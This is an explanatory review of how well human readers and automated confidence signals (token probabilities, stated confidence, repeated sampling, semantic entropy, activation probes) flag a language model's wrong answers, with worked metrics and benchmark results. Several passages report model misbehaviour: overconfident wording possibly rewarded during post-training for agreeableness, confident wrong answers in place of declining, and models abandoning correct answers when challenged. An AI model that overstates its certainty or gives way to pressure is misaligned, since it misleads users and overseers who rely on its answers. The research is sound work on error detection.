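# Human judgment versus automated confidence signals for flagging wrong model answers

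## What does it mean to flag a wrong answer, and how is flagging scored?

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word piece. Its wrong answers are fluent and often read much like its right ones, so users need some way to find them. A flag is a mark showing that an answer, or part of one, may be wrong, and either a reader or a program can attach it. A reader judges the answer using knowledge, common sense or a quick search, while a program computes a confidence signal, a number meant to track how likely the answer is to be correct. Some of these signals come from the probabilities the model gave to its own words, and others from asking the model how sure it is or checking whether it repeats the same answer when asked again.

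### Answering, judging and relying

Studies of how well people catch a model's errors use different tasks, and a result from one task does not apply to another.

In some studies, people answer the questions themselves. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, collected answers and confidence ratings from more than 420 people and separately had the model GPT-5-mini answer the same items. A researcher can turn such data into flags by marking every item on which the person and the model disagree, but the accuracy of those flags depends on how much the person knows. The participants' majority answer was right on 49.9% of the test items and the model's on 68.9%, so a disagreement was fairly weak evidence that the model had erred.

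Judging a given answer is a different skill from producing one. A reader who could not solve an equation can still check a proposed solution by substituting it. For example, in *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), raters searched the web and then rated the accuracy of a sentence written by Google's Gemini model. The task also depends on whether the reader sees the model's justification. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compares the two conditions in a small study of 19 undergraduates and 40 competition-level mathematics problems. Participants judged 83.6% of answers correctly from the answer alone and 80.9% when they also saw the justification.

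Relying means adopting the model's answer as one's own decision. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis (2026) distinguish reliance, a behavior, from trust, an attitude. Over-reliance is accepting a wrong answer, and under-reliance is rejecting a right one. A person can doubt an answer and still sensibly rely on it. For example, a reader might think a model's choice among four options has a 40% chance of being right, when the only alternative is a guess with a 25% chance. The reader would flag the model's answer as probably wrong, but using it is still better than guessing.

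Acceptance rates therefore mix two things, the ability to tell good advice from bad and a general willingness to take advice. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) separates them formally, and Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, do so with data from ten earlier datasets. When an AI system contradicted a person's first judgment and was right, people switched to its answer 34% of the time. When it contradicted them and was wrong, they switched 20% of the time. They had some ability to tell the cases apart, but mostly they stayed with what they already thought. (Berger and colleagues count following correct advice as a "hit". In error detection a hit is a wrong answer that gets a flag.)

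In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), participants estimated the probability that a model's multiple-choice answer was correct, then chose an answer themselves with the model's help. Only the estimates measure how well participants detected errors.

### Discrimination and calibration

Discrimination is the ability to give correct answers higher confidence than incorrect ones. The usual measure is the AUC, short for "area under the curve". To compute it, take every possible pair of one correct and one incorrect answer and count the pairs in which the correct answer has the higher score:

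AUC = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher + ½ × tied pairs) ÷ (number of correct answers × number of incorrect answers)

Some authors leave out the term for ties, which matters little when ties are rare. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) describes the AUC as how often you would win a bet that a randomly drawn correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn incorrect one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin flip, and 1 means that every correct answer has higher confidence than every incorrect one.

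The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, which makes it useful for comparing signals that run on different scales. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses it for that reason. A model's stated confidence, the agreement among repeated samples, and the percentages a human reader writes down all rank the answers, even though stated confidence is often too high across the board and agreement among a handful of samples can take only a few values.

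Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. If a source is well calibrated, the answers to which it gives 80% turn out to be right 80% of the time. The standard measure, expected calibration error, sorts answers into bins by confidence, for instance 0–10%, 10–20% and so on, and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin:

Calibration error = sum over bins of (n_b ÷ N) × |accuracy in bin b − mean confidence in bin b|

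Here N is the total number of answers and n_b is the number in bin b. A score of zero is perfect. Because the formula takes absolute values, a poor score does not show whether the source was overconfident or underconfident, as Steyvers and colleagues note. The choice of bins can also affect the score. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026), a probe (a small classifier trained on a model's internal activity) had a calibration error of 0.050 with 15 bins and 0.034 with 10.

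A source can do well on one of these measures and badly on the other. Take four answers, two of them correct, and two sources that rate them:

| | Source A | Source B |
|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 (correct) | 50% | 99% |
| Answer 2 (correct) | 50% | 98% |
| Answer 3 (wrong) | 50% | 97% |
| Answer 4 (wrong) | 50% | 96% |
| Calibration error | 0 | 0.475 |
| AUC | 0.5 | 1 |

Source A gives every answer 50% confidence, and half of the answers are right, so its calibration is perfect. But it is useless for finding errors, because all four pairs are ties. Source B ranks both correct answers above both wrong ones, so its AUC is 1. But its average confidence is 97.5% and half of the answers are right, so its calibration error is 47.5 percentage points.

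Both halves of the example appear in the literature. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) describe assigning a score of 0.6 to every answer from a model that is right 60% of the time. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) makes the same point about any constant score equal to overall accuracy. For the reverse case, *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that inflating all of a model's confidences by the same amount leaves its AUC unchanged.

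That last work treats this as a weakness of the AUC, because a confidence figure that means nothing in itself is of limited use in deployment. The objection is valid when people see the figure, since "97%" on a wrong answer will mislead them. But discrimination matters more for deciding which answers to flag. Given a batch of answers whose correctness is known, a developer can relabel Source B's scores to match observed accuracy, but relabeling can't help Source A because it gives right and wrong answers the same score.

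Real signals show a milder version of the same split. Ghosh and colleagues compared signals from small open-weight models on 842 questions, of which the models answered 28% correctly. Stated confidence had a calibration error of 0.037, against 0.070 for agreement among ten repeated samples, largely because it stayed near the models' overall accuracy, much as Source A does. Agreement had the higher resolution, at 0.064 against 0.032 for stated confidence. Resolution measures how far the accuracy in each confidence bin departs from the overall accuracy, so it is higher for signals that sort right answers from wrong ones.

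### Hits, false alarms and the threshold

A flag is a yes-or-no mark, so scoring it takes two numbers: the hit rate, which is the share of wrong answers that get flagged, and the false alarm rate, which is the share of correct answers that get flagged.

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong, and a detector has a hit rate of 60% and a false alarm rate of 15%. The detector flags 60 of the wrong answers and 135 of the 900 correct ones.

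| | Wrong | Correct | Total | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 60 | 135 | 195 | 31% |
| Not flagged | 40 | 765 | 805 | 5% |
| All answers | 100 | 900 | 1,000 | 10% |

The flags carry real information. A flagged answer is about three times as likely to be wrong as an average one, and an unflagged answer half as likely. Even so, more than two thirds of the flags sit on correct answers, and 40 errors remain among the answers that look clean. (These shares also depend on how common errors are, whereas the hit and false alarm rates by themselves do not.)

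The example also shows why overall accuracy is a poor score for error detection. This detector gives the right verdict on 825 of the 1,000 answers, or 82.5%. A reader who accepts every answer is right about 90% of them but catches no errors. Zhu and colleagues use the same 90% case to argue for giving wrong answers and correct answers equal weight in the score.

A confidence signal produces flags only once somebody sets a threshold and flags every answer that scores below it. Raising the threshold catches more errors and also flags more correct answers. To see how fast one rises with the other, assume that the scores of correct and of wrong answers each follow a bell curve of the same width. The detector above then has an AUC of about 0.82, and moving its threshold gives figures like these:

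| Threshold | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Flags | Flags that are right | Errors left unflagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 36% | 5% | 81 | 44% | 64 |
| As above | 60% | 15% | 195 | 31% | 40 |
| Loose | 78% | 30% | 348 | 22% | 22 |

The ability to tell right answers from wrong ones is the same in all three rows. The best row depends on how bad a missed error is compared with a wasted check, which differs between a question about a drug dose and one in a pub quiz.

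An AUC of 0.82 is also fairly typical. Yona and colleagues reviewed published results and found that values for realistic factual questions cluster between 0.70 and 0.85. They simulated a well-calibrated model with an AUC of 0.71 that was wrong 25% of the time. Reducing errors to 5% by withholding doubtful answers also meant withholding 52% of the correct ones. At an AUC of 0.85, about 28% of correct answers were still withheld, and the loss became negligible only at around 0.95.

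### Comparing a reader with a signal

A hit rate alone proves very little, because a checker can raise it by flagging more answers and accepting more false alarms. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested language models as checkers of bibliography entries, some genuine and some with invented or altered details. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Claude Opus 4.7 flagged similar shares of the bad entries, 91.1% and 90.6%, but DeepSeek-V3.2 also flagged 70.2% of the valid entries, compared with 15.4% for Claude Opus 4.7. In the 1,000-answer example, those rates would mean false flags on about 632 correct answers for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 139 for Claude Opus 4.7.

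That case is easy to judge, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's is harder. It caught only 47.6% of the bad entries but wrongly flagged just 5.0% of the valid ones. It may be worse than Claude Opus 4.7 at telling good entries from bad, or it may just flag less readily. Human readers also differ in how readily they flag, because some are more suspicious by temperament.

The remedy is to compare hit rates at the same false alarm rate. A reader who gives yes-or-no verdicts has one false alarm rate, and researchers can adjust a program's threshold to match it. In breast cancer screening, *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening* set an AI system's threshold so that it recalled the same share of healthy breasts as the average human reader, about 21%. At that setting, the system caught 92.1% of the breasts with cancer and the average reader caught 87.5%, a difference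 just short of conventional statistical significance (p = 0.051). Such matching is far from routine even in that field. Of nine studies that *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* pooled to estimate sensitivity and specificity, only three matched the threshold to a human reader's specificity. Two others tuned the threshold on the same data they used for evaluation, which inflates the measured accuracy.

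Both sources must also be tested on the same answers. Obvious errors are easier to catch than subtle ones, so a reader tested on easy material can appear to beat a signal tested on hard material. Uneven coverage can also distort a comparison between two automated signals. When Ghosh and colleagues first pooled all their data, stated confidence and agreement between samples had similar calibration errors, 0.036 and 0.043, but the first figure covered 1,166 questions and the second covered 2,451. The gap between 0.037 and 0.070 appeared only on the 842 questions for which every signal was available.

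People and programs can also work together through routing, where a system uses the automated verdict when confidence is high and sends the rest to a person. Jain and colleagues did this with an AI fact-checker. Routing helps only if people are more accurate than the program on the answers sent to them.

Complementarity means that people and automated judgment together are more accurate than either alone. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) defines it as a yes-or-no property of a human–AI team on a particular task and dataset. It is possible only where people and programs make different mistakes, and *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) found that it does not arise by default.

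## How well do token probabilities, stated confidence and repeated sampling detect errors?

The question "What is the capital of Australia?" illustrates how the main automated confidence signals work. The answer is Canberra, though many people say Sydney. The numbers in this example are invented.

### The signals on one short question

A language model computes a probability for every token (a word or word piece) that could come next. Suppose the question has four options, and the model gives Canberra a probability of 0.60, Sydney 0.30, Melbourne 0.08 and Perth 0.02. It picks Canberra, and the token probability of 0.60 is the confidence signal.

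Free text takes one more step. If the model writes "The capital is Canberra" and the four words have probabilities of 0.90, 0.95, 0.98 and 0.60, the probability of the whole sequence is their product, 0.50. Longer answers have lower products simply because they contain more tokens, so a common correction takes the geometric mean over the T tokens:

Length-normalised probability = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T)^(1/T)

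Here that gives 0.84. But the correction lets the high probabilities of three purely grammatical words hide the doubt about the fourth, the only one that matters. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) describes variants that try to fix this. One gives more weight to tokens that carry the meaning. Another, claim-conditioned probability, checks whether the alternative tokens would have changed the claim.

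The model can also grade its own answer. A second prompt shows it the question and the answer "Canberra" and asks whether the answer is true. The signal is the probability the model gives to the word "True", say 0.75. Kadavath and colleagues introduced this measure, known as P(True), in 2022. They found that such self-evaluations tracked accuracy to some extent in sufficiently large models, according to *Certainty robustness* (Saadat and Nemzer, 2026).

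Asking a chat model "Are you sure?" is not a substitute for P(True), because it produces a new reply instead of a probability and the model may treat the question as a hint that its answer was wrong. When Saadat and Nemzer challenged four models in this way on 200 reasoning and mathematics questions, some of the models abandoned correct answers.

Stated confidence is simpler to get. The prompt asks for a percentage along with the answer, and the model writes, for instance, "Canberra, 90%".

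Measuring self-consistency requires running the model several times on the same question, with some randomness in its choice of words. If the model says Canberra in six of ten runs, Sydney in three and Melbourne in one, its most common answer is Canberra and its self-consistency is 0.6.

Semantic entropy uses the same ten samples but looks at the whole spread of answers. A program first groups the samples by meaning, so that "Canberra" and "It's Canberra, not Sydney" fall into one cluster. It then computes the share p_k of samples in each cluster k and adds up:

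Semantic entropy = −Σ p_k × ln(p_k)

For the ten samples this is −(0.6 × ln 0.6 + 0.3 × ln 0.3 + 0.1 × ln 0.1) ≈ 0.90. If all ten samples had the same meaning, the entropy would be 0, and if all ten differed it would be ln 10, or about 2.30. Entropy can differ between cases with the same self-consistency. Six samples for Canberra and four for Sydney give an entropy of 0.67, while six for Canberra and one each for four other cities give 1.23. Self-consistency is 0.6 in both cases.

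Versions of semantic entropy differ in how they group the sampled answers. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) groups two answers together if each implies the other. *From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) turns each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and groups answers whose lists are similar enough. Versions also differ in whether they count samples, as above, or weight each sample by its probability.

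Sampled answers can differ widely in meaning without being wrong. Pawar and colleagues give the example of asking how many jurors sit in a criminal trial. The answers 6, 7, 12 and 15 are all acceptable because the number depends on the jurisdiction. A model that has learned this may vary its answer and look uncertain.

### What the signals cost and who can get them

| Signal | Model runs | Available to a chat user? | Available to a developer? |
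|---|---|---|---|
| Token or sequence probability | 1 | No | Only if the provider returns token probabilities |
| P(True) | 1, plus a short check | No | Only if the provider returns token probabilities |
| Stated confidence | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Self-consistency | Often 5 to 20 | Yes, by asking repeatedly in fresh chats | Yes |
| Semantic entropy | Often 5 to 20, plus grouping | Hardly | Yes |

Commercial providers sell access through an interface (API) that returns the text and sometimes token probabilities, but not the model's internal activity, so only the provider can run probes.

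Even where token probabilities are available, they can be incomplete. When Pawar and colleagues requested the five most likely candidates for each token, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 returned only the one it generated. On a set of finance and law questions, using five candidates per token instead of one raised the AUC of one token-based score from 0.621 to 0.735. The extra candidates made little difference on other question sets.

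Repeated sampling works with any model, but each sample takes more compute. Reasoning models need especially large amounts because they write out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* allowed up to 60,000 tokens per sample, so eight samples could use up to 480,000 tokens.

Gupta, Panicker and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Is the Key*, propose a method that needs less computation. Their program picks out the key facts in an answer, turns each into a question and checks whether the model gives the same fact again. For example, it might turn a sentence listing Argentina's World Cup wins as 1978, 1986 and 2006 into a question about the years. If the model now gives 1978, 1986 and 2022, the program marks the years as the doubtful part of the answer.

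### Performance by task and model

Most of these methods date from 2022 to 2024. Self-consistency, introduced in 2022, takes a majority vote among sampled answers to raise accuracy on mathematics and common-sense questions. Researchers then began using the size of the majority as a confidence signal. Semantic entropy followed in 2023 and became a standard baseline after a 2024 paper in *Nature*. Early work also showed the limits of making models larger. On TruthfulQA, a 2022 set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the best model was truthful on 58% of questions, compared with 94% for people.

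For reasoning models, the most systematic comparison is *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*. It covers 17 tasks and three mid-sized open models: gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-R1-8B. The table's combined signal is the unweighted average of stated confidence and self-consistency.

| AUC, averaged over models and tasks | Mathematics | Science and engineering | Humanities and other |
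|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, 1 sample | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Stated confidence, 8 samples | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Self-consistency, 2 samples | 0.706 | 0.666 | 0.633 |
| Self-consistency, 8 samples | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Combined, 2 samples | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |
| Combined, 8 samples | 0.884 | 0.820 | 0.770 |

On average, combining stated confidence with self-consistency over two samples detected errors better than using either signal alone over eight, so a developer with a fixed budget gains more from asking for a confidence figure than from sampling again. Results varied widely by subject. Stated confidence from a single sample had an AUC of 0.792 on business questions but only 0.574 on law, which is not far above chance. Self-consistency over eight samples did better on law, at 0.668.

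Stated confidence is less useful in some models. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), the small non-reasoning model Gemma 3 4B placed 97.7% of its confidence ratings at the top of the scale, and their AUC was 0.554. A signal computed from the same model's token probabilities was better at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUC of 0.701.

Pawar and colleagues tested commercial models on seven datasets, drawing ten samples per question (twenty for images of handwritten cheques). The results for GPT-5.4 include plain semantic entropy, which sorts the samples into clusters, and a graded version, which measures how similar they are. The token-based score normally combines how evenly the model spread its probability over the leading candidates for each token with how much its average token probability varied from sample to sample. GPT-5.4 returned only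 one candidate per token, so only the second measure was available.

| AUC for GPT-5.4 | Semantic entropy | Graded version | Token-based score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance and law facts | 0.507 | 0.538 | 0.721 |
| Ambiguous questions (AmbigQA) | 0.623 | 0.629 | 0.630 |
| Questions that combine several facts (HotpotQA) | 0.624 | 0.668 | 0.709 |
| Answers found in a passage (SQuAD) | 0.481 | 0.549 | 0.745 |
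| Summaries of financial texts | 0.492 | 0.750 | 0.560 |
| Questions on long documents | 0.620 | 0.620 | 0.685 |
| Handwritten cheques | 0.500 | 0.774 | 0.812 |

Plain semantic entropy was at or near chance on four of the seven datasets, and no signal performed best on all seven. The datasets are small. The long-document one has 30 questions, and the others have at most 200 each. On every dataset, the confidence interval of the best method overlapped that of at least one other method. Results also varied by model. The token-based score on SQuAD was 0.451 for GPT-4.1-mini, slightly worse than chance, and 0.745 for GPT-5.4.

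Labelled examples from the intended task can help detect errors. Pawar and colleagues trained a classifier on both token-based and sample-based features. It had the best or joint-best AUC in 11 of 26 combinations of model and dataset, and was within 0.05 of the best in 20.

Agnimo and colleagues found similar instability on a larger scale. They ranked 46 signals on four tasks with three older open models, Mistral-7B and two sizes of Llama 2, and measured how well the rankings agreed, with 1 meaning perfect agreement and 0 meaning none. Average agreement was between 0.09 and 0.13 across tasks with the same model, and between 0.30 and 0.71 across models on the same task. A signal that does well on trivia questions may therefore do poorly on summaries, even for the same model.

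In one of their settings, where Llama-2-13B answered from supplied documents, the number of tokens in the answer had an AUC of 0.75, while the best of the 46 signals reached 0.69. Token count did well because longer answers contain more claims and so more chances for error. Among the shortest fifth of answers, 27% contained an unsupported statement, compared with 85% among the longest fifth. Among answers of similar length, token count was barely better than chance. Any signal that rises with length can therefore score well on such data without detecting anything about the content.

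### What post-training does to the signals

Developers first train a model to predict text, then adjust it through post-training to follow instructions, please users or solve problems. OpenAI published the best-known direct comparison of the two stages in its 2023 technical report on GPT-4. On multiple-choice exam questions, the model's token probabilities closely matched its accuracy before post-training and matched it less closely afterward.

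Saadat and Nemzer suggest that models use overconfident wording because the text they learn from rarely contains admissions of ignorance, and because people who rate replies during post-training may reward an agreeable answer over a correct one. This is plausible, but their experiment did not test it.

Post-training can also target confidence directly, with mixed results. A 2022 study trained a model to express its confidence in words, which brought its stated confidence closer to its actual accuracy. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* reports a failed attempt to train Gemma 3 4B to state a confidence that reflected its self-consistency. Nearly all the training targets were high, so the model did best in training by stating 95% whatever the question.

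Reasoning models receive further post-training that rewards answers a program can check, mostly in mathematics. Their combined confidence signal is also best in mathematics, at 0.884 with eight samples. The training may improve confidence signals, but mathematics questions differ from others in many ways that could also explain the result. Extended reasoning seems to weaken self-consistency. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* compared long and short reasoning in gpt-oss-20b with the same total number of tokens, and found that agreement between samples was a markedly poorer signal under long reasoning. This is possibly because the model already considers and discards alternatives within a single chain, so fewer appear as differences between samples.

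### Errors that the model repeats with confidence

Suppose the model in the example answers "Sydney" in all ten runs. Self-consistency is 1 and semantic entropy is 0, just as if the model had answered "Canberra" ten times. Methods that convert entropy into a confidence score, such as the one in *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026), give the wrong answer a confidence of 100%.

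Models often give the same wrong answer in every sample. When all the samples fall into one cluster, semantic entropy is zero. Pawar and colleagues found that this happened on 39% of the questions with wrong or unsupported answers in AmbigQA and 99% of those in the financial summaries, with the other five datasets in between. *Semantic Energy* (Ma, Pan and colleagues, 2025) reports that in some datasets, nearly half of the answers were wrong even when every sample had the same meaning.

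The 99% figure probably overstates how often the model repeats itself exactly. The financial texts contain similar names and figures that are easy to mix up, and two summaries that differ in a single number can still be similar enough to share a cluster. On GPT-5.4's summaries, the graded version of semantic entropy had an AUC of 0.750, compared with 0.492 for the clustered version, so the samples must have differed in ways that help detect errors. The graded version is not reliable, however, since its AUC with GPT-4.1-mini was 0.468, no better than chance.

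Repeated sampling misses a larger share of errors in larger models. Tan and colleagues call an error self-consistent if fifteen random samples all have the same meaning as the model's default answer, so sampling cannot detect it. They counted these errors on trivia and science questions in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. As the models grew, errors that varied between samples became much rarer, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly. The largest of these models date from 2024, so it is uncertain whether the trend continues in the much stronger models of late 2026.

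Tan and colleagues also measured how well each signal detects the two kinds of error. They built one test set whose wrong answers were all self-consistent and another whose wrong answers all varied. The ranges below cover four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and two sets of questions.

| Signal | AUC on errors that vary | AUC on errors that repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
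| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |

Of the three methods, semantic entropy is the best at detecting errors that vary across samples and the worst at detecting errors that repeat. Its detection score can fall below 0.5 on repeated errors, because they all have entropy near zero, while some correct answers vary a little and so look less certain. P(True) declines least on repeated errors, perhaps because judging a proposed answer gives the model a second chance to detect a problem. Probes also do worse on repeated errors, but they decline less than semantic entropy.

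#### How much token probabilities recover

When all samples agree in meaning, token probabilities may still show uncertainty. Pawar and colleagues tested this on questions where semantic entropy was zero. Token-based uncertainty was higher for the typical wrong answer than for the typical right one on six of the seven datasets, all except SQuAD.

But the overlap was large. Depending on the dataset, between 21% and 56% of these wrong answers looked more certain than the median right answer. A useless signal would give about 50%, so token probabilities added information on the best dataset but none on the worst. Neither signal can catch the wrong answers on the confident side of the median unless the user also flags more than half of the correct answers.

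Ma and colleagues tried to improve detection by using logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. The conversion keeps only the differences between scores, so if every candidate's score drops by the same amount, the probabilities do not change. The lower scores may still indicate that the model had little training data on the subject. Ma and colleagues therefore averaged the logits of the words in the answer and treated low values as a sign of doubt. On questions where all samples agreed, semantic entropy was by construction no better than chance, at 0.5, while the new score reached 0.589 to 0.667 across two models and two datasets. This is still weak, and the method requires access to the model's raw scores.

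Changing how the samples are drawn does not reliably help either. A higher temperature makes sampling more random, which should break up false agreement. It did on HotpotQA, where the share of questions with a single cluster fell from 89% to 79% as the temperature rose, and the average AUC of the trained classifiers rose from 0.634 at a temperature of 0.5 to 0.706 at 1.2. But on AmbigQA, the AUC fell from 0.700 to 0.461 with the same change. Drawing more samples produced no consistent gain.

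#### Why these errors stay hidden

Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When the Wrong Key Wins*, distinguish several reasons for a wrong answer. A model may lack the knowledge, or its reasoning may be unstable and lead to different answers each time. Both tend to produce disagreement that sampling can detect. But a model may also have learned something false, in which case it has no reason to hesitate. Tong and colleagues put 47.6% of Llama-3.1-8B's errors on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, in this class. Unstable reasoning accounted for just 2.4%. (They assigned these labels by testing the model's knowledge separately and sampling its answers, so the shares are rough.)

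Sometimes a model has learned the relevant facts, but a misleading detail in the question leads it to the wrong answer. In one example, the model must choose between the musicians Eric Clapton and Rod Stewart. The question mentions the label Warner Bros. Records, which fits both, and adds that the musician was not associated with the All-Stars, which rules out Clapton. The model still picks Clapton, possibly because it associates the label more strongly with him.

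To find such errors, Tong and colleagues remove influential words from the question and observe how the model's preference shifts. A classifier trained on these shifts had an AUC of 0.949 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.708 for semantic entropy. This large improvement is not fully consistent with their explanation, because misleading details accounted for only 11.2% of the errors on that dataset. The method also requires labelled training data, a competing answer and access to the model's internals. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, its AUC was 0.747, lower than the 0.790 achieved by a simpler check of agreement between samples.

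A second model from another developer can expose many errors that repeated sampling of the first would miss, though this requires running both. Tan and colleagues found that errors one model makes consistently rarely carry over to another. Llama-3.1-70B repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B had done so. Comparing models would still miss misconceptions that are widespread in the training data of both.

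### Does the decision to answer signal knowledge?

Models can also decline to answer. If they did so whenever they lacked the knowledge, any answer they gave would be a useful confidence signal that every user could see. AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2025), tests whether models do this with about 6,000 difficult questions from fields such as law, health and engineering. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers as a share of all the questions the model failed to answer correctly, including those where it admitted that it did not know.

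In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported how often two OpenAI models gave a wrong answer instead of declining, among the questions they could not get right. The rate was 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra, both at maximum effort. If declining to answer counts as a flag, the older model flagged 8% of these questions and the newer one 49%. Accuracy did not fall, but GPT-6 Astra still gave confident-looking answers to about half of the questions it could not get right.

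The most accurate model is not necessarily the best at declining questions it can't answer. In the late-2026 edition of Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, while Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate among the models listed. Claude Fable 5.1's overall score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, was 46, so about 22% of its responses were wrong and it declined only about 10% of the questions (ignoring partly correct answers). Knowing that it answered a question rather than declining therefore raises the chance that it was right from 68% to only about 76%.

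A low hallucination rate can be misleading, because a model can achieve one by declining to answer nearly every question. In August 2026, the lowest rate in Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. The rate excludes false alarms, which are questions the model declined but would have answered correctly.

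## Do probes of a model's internal activity detect errors that its outputs hide?

Token probabilities, stated confidence and repeated samples all come from a model's output. The model also has internal activity that users never see. Each layer represents each token as a list of numbers, called activations. Gemma 3 27B, for example, has 62 layers, and each produces 5,376 numbers per token. A correctness probe is a small classifier that takes some of these numbers and predicts whether the answer is right.

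### How to build a probe

A developer who wanted a probe for trivia questions would take four steps:

1. Put a large set of questions with known answers to the model, and label each reply correct or incorrect.
2. Record the activations at one layer and one token for each reply.
3. Fit a logistic regression that predicts the labels from the activations.
4. Test it on questions left out of the training data, and then on other datasets.

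Logistic regression gives each activation a weight, adds up the weighted activations and converts the sum into a probability:

Probability that the answer is correct = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d + b))

Here h₁ to h_d are the activations, w₁ to w_d are their weights and b is a constant. Suppose a token had only two activations, 2 and −1, and training had produced weights of 0.8 and 0.3 and a constant of −0.5. The sum would be 0.8 and the probability 69%. More complex classifiers don't seem to help. In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026), linear probes like this one outperformed non-linear ones.

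How well a probe detects errors depends heavily on which token it reads. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, give the example of a reply that begins "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford" and goes on to describe the city. The activations at "Hartford", the word that makes the reply right or wrong, are the most informative. On trivia questions answered by Mistral-7B-Instruct, a probe at the answer itself had an AUC of 0.85, compared with 0.71 at the last token of the reply and 0.76 at the end of the question, before the model had written anything.

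Training a probe takes little computation once the labels exist. In *No Answer Needed*, Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) used an even simpler probe. It subtracts the average activations for the other questions from the average for correctly answered ones, then scores a new question by how far its activations lie along the resulting direction. About 160 labelled questions gave robust results, and 2,560 did as well as the full set of 48,540. Training took less than three minutes on an ordinary processor.

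Probes are easy to test incorrectly. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) reports that an earlier paper on the same model had inflated results, partly because examples built from the same source item appeared in both the training and test data. To prevent this overlap, all the answers to a question have to go into either the training data or the test data.

### Semantic entropy probes

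Semantic entropy needs around ten sampled answers per question. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, avoid most of this computation by predicting the spread of the samples from a single answer's activations. To train the probe, the developer has the model answer each question once and stores the activations. The model then answers the same question ten more times at a high temperature, and a program computes the semantic entropy and labels it high or low. The developer trains a logistic regression to predict that label from the stored activations. The trained probe needs only one answer, or just the question if the developer trained it on the question's last token.

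This method doesn't require the right answers, so a developer can train the probe on any suitable set of questions. The probe predicted whether entropy was high or low with an AUC of 0.7 to 0.95, depending on the model and dataset. Some of the highest figures came from a biomedical dataset with many yes-or-no questions. These tend to have low entropy because few different answers are possible, so the probe may simply have detected the question type.

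A separate test suggests that the probe responds to the model's uncertainty. Kossen and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B passages containing the answers to trivia questions, which raised its accuracy from 26% to 78% and cut its average semantic entropy from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predictions also fell, though its training data included no such passages.

The semantic entropy probe detected errors less accurately than methods that draw ten extra samples. It probably also shares their main weakness, because even a probe that predicted entropy perfectly would miss errors that the model repeats in every sample.

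### How much probes add to output signals

In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained classifiers on activations to tell true statements from false ones. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) reports their accuracy as 60–80%. Orgad and colleagues then tested probes on answers that models wrote freely, across ten datasets. On trivia, their best probe had an AUC of 0.85 for Mistral-7B-Instruct and 0.83 for Llama 3 8B Instruct, while the best signal based on outputs reached 0.75 and 0.79. The gap was much wider on Winobias, a test of gender stereotypes in language, where the best probe reached 0.92 for Mistral and 0.93 for Llama, and the best output-based signal reached 0.59 and 0.63.

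In a more recent comparison, *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026) tested several probes. The one in this table averages the activations of several tokens.

| AUC | Token probability | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, Fanar1-9B | 0.597 | 0.530 | 0.734 |
| TruthfulQA, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.591 | 0.537 | 0.761 |
| TruthfulQA, Gemma3-12B | 0.545 | 0.598 | 0.733 |
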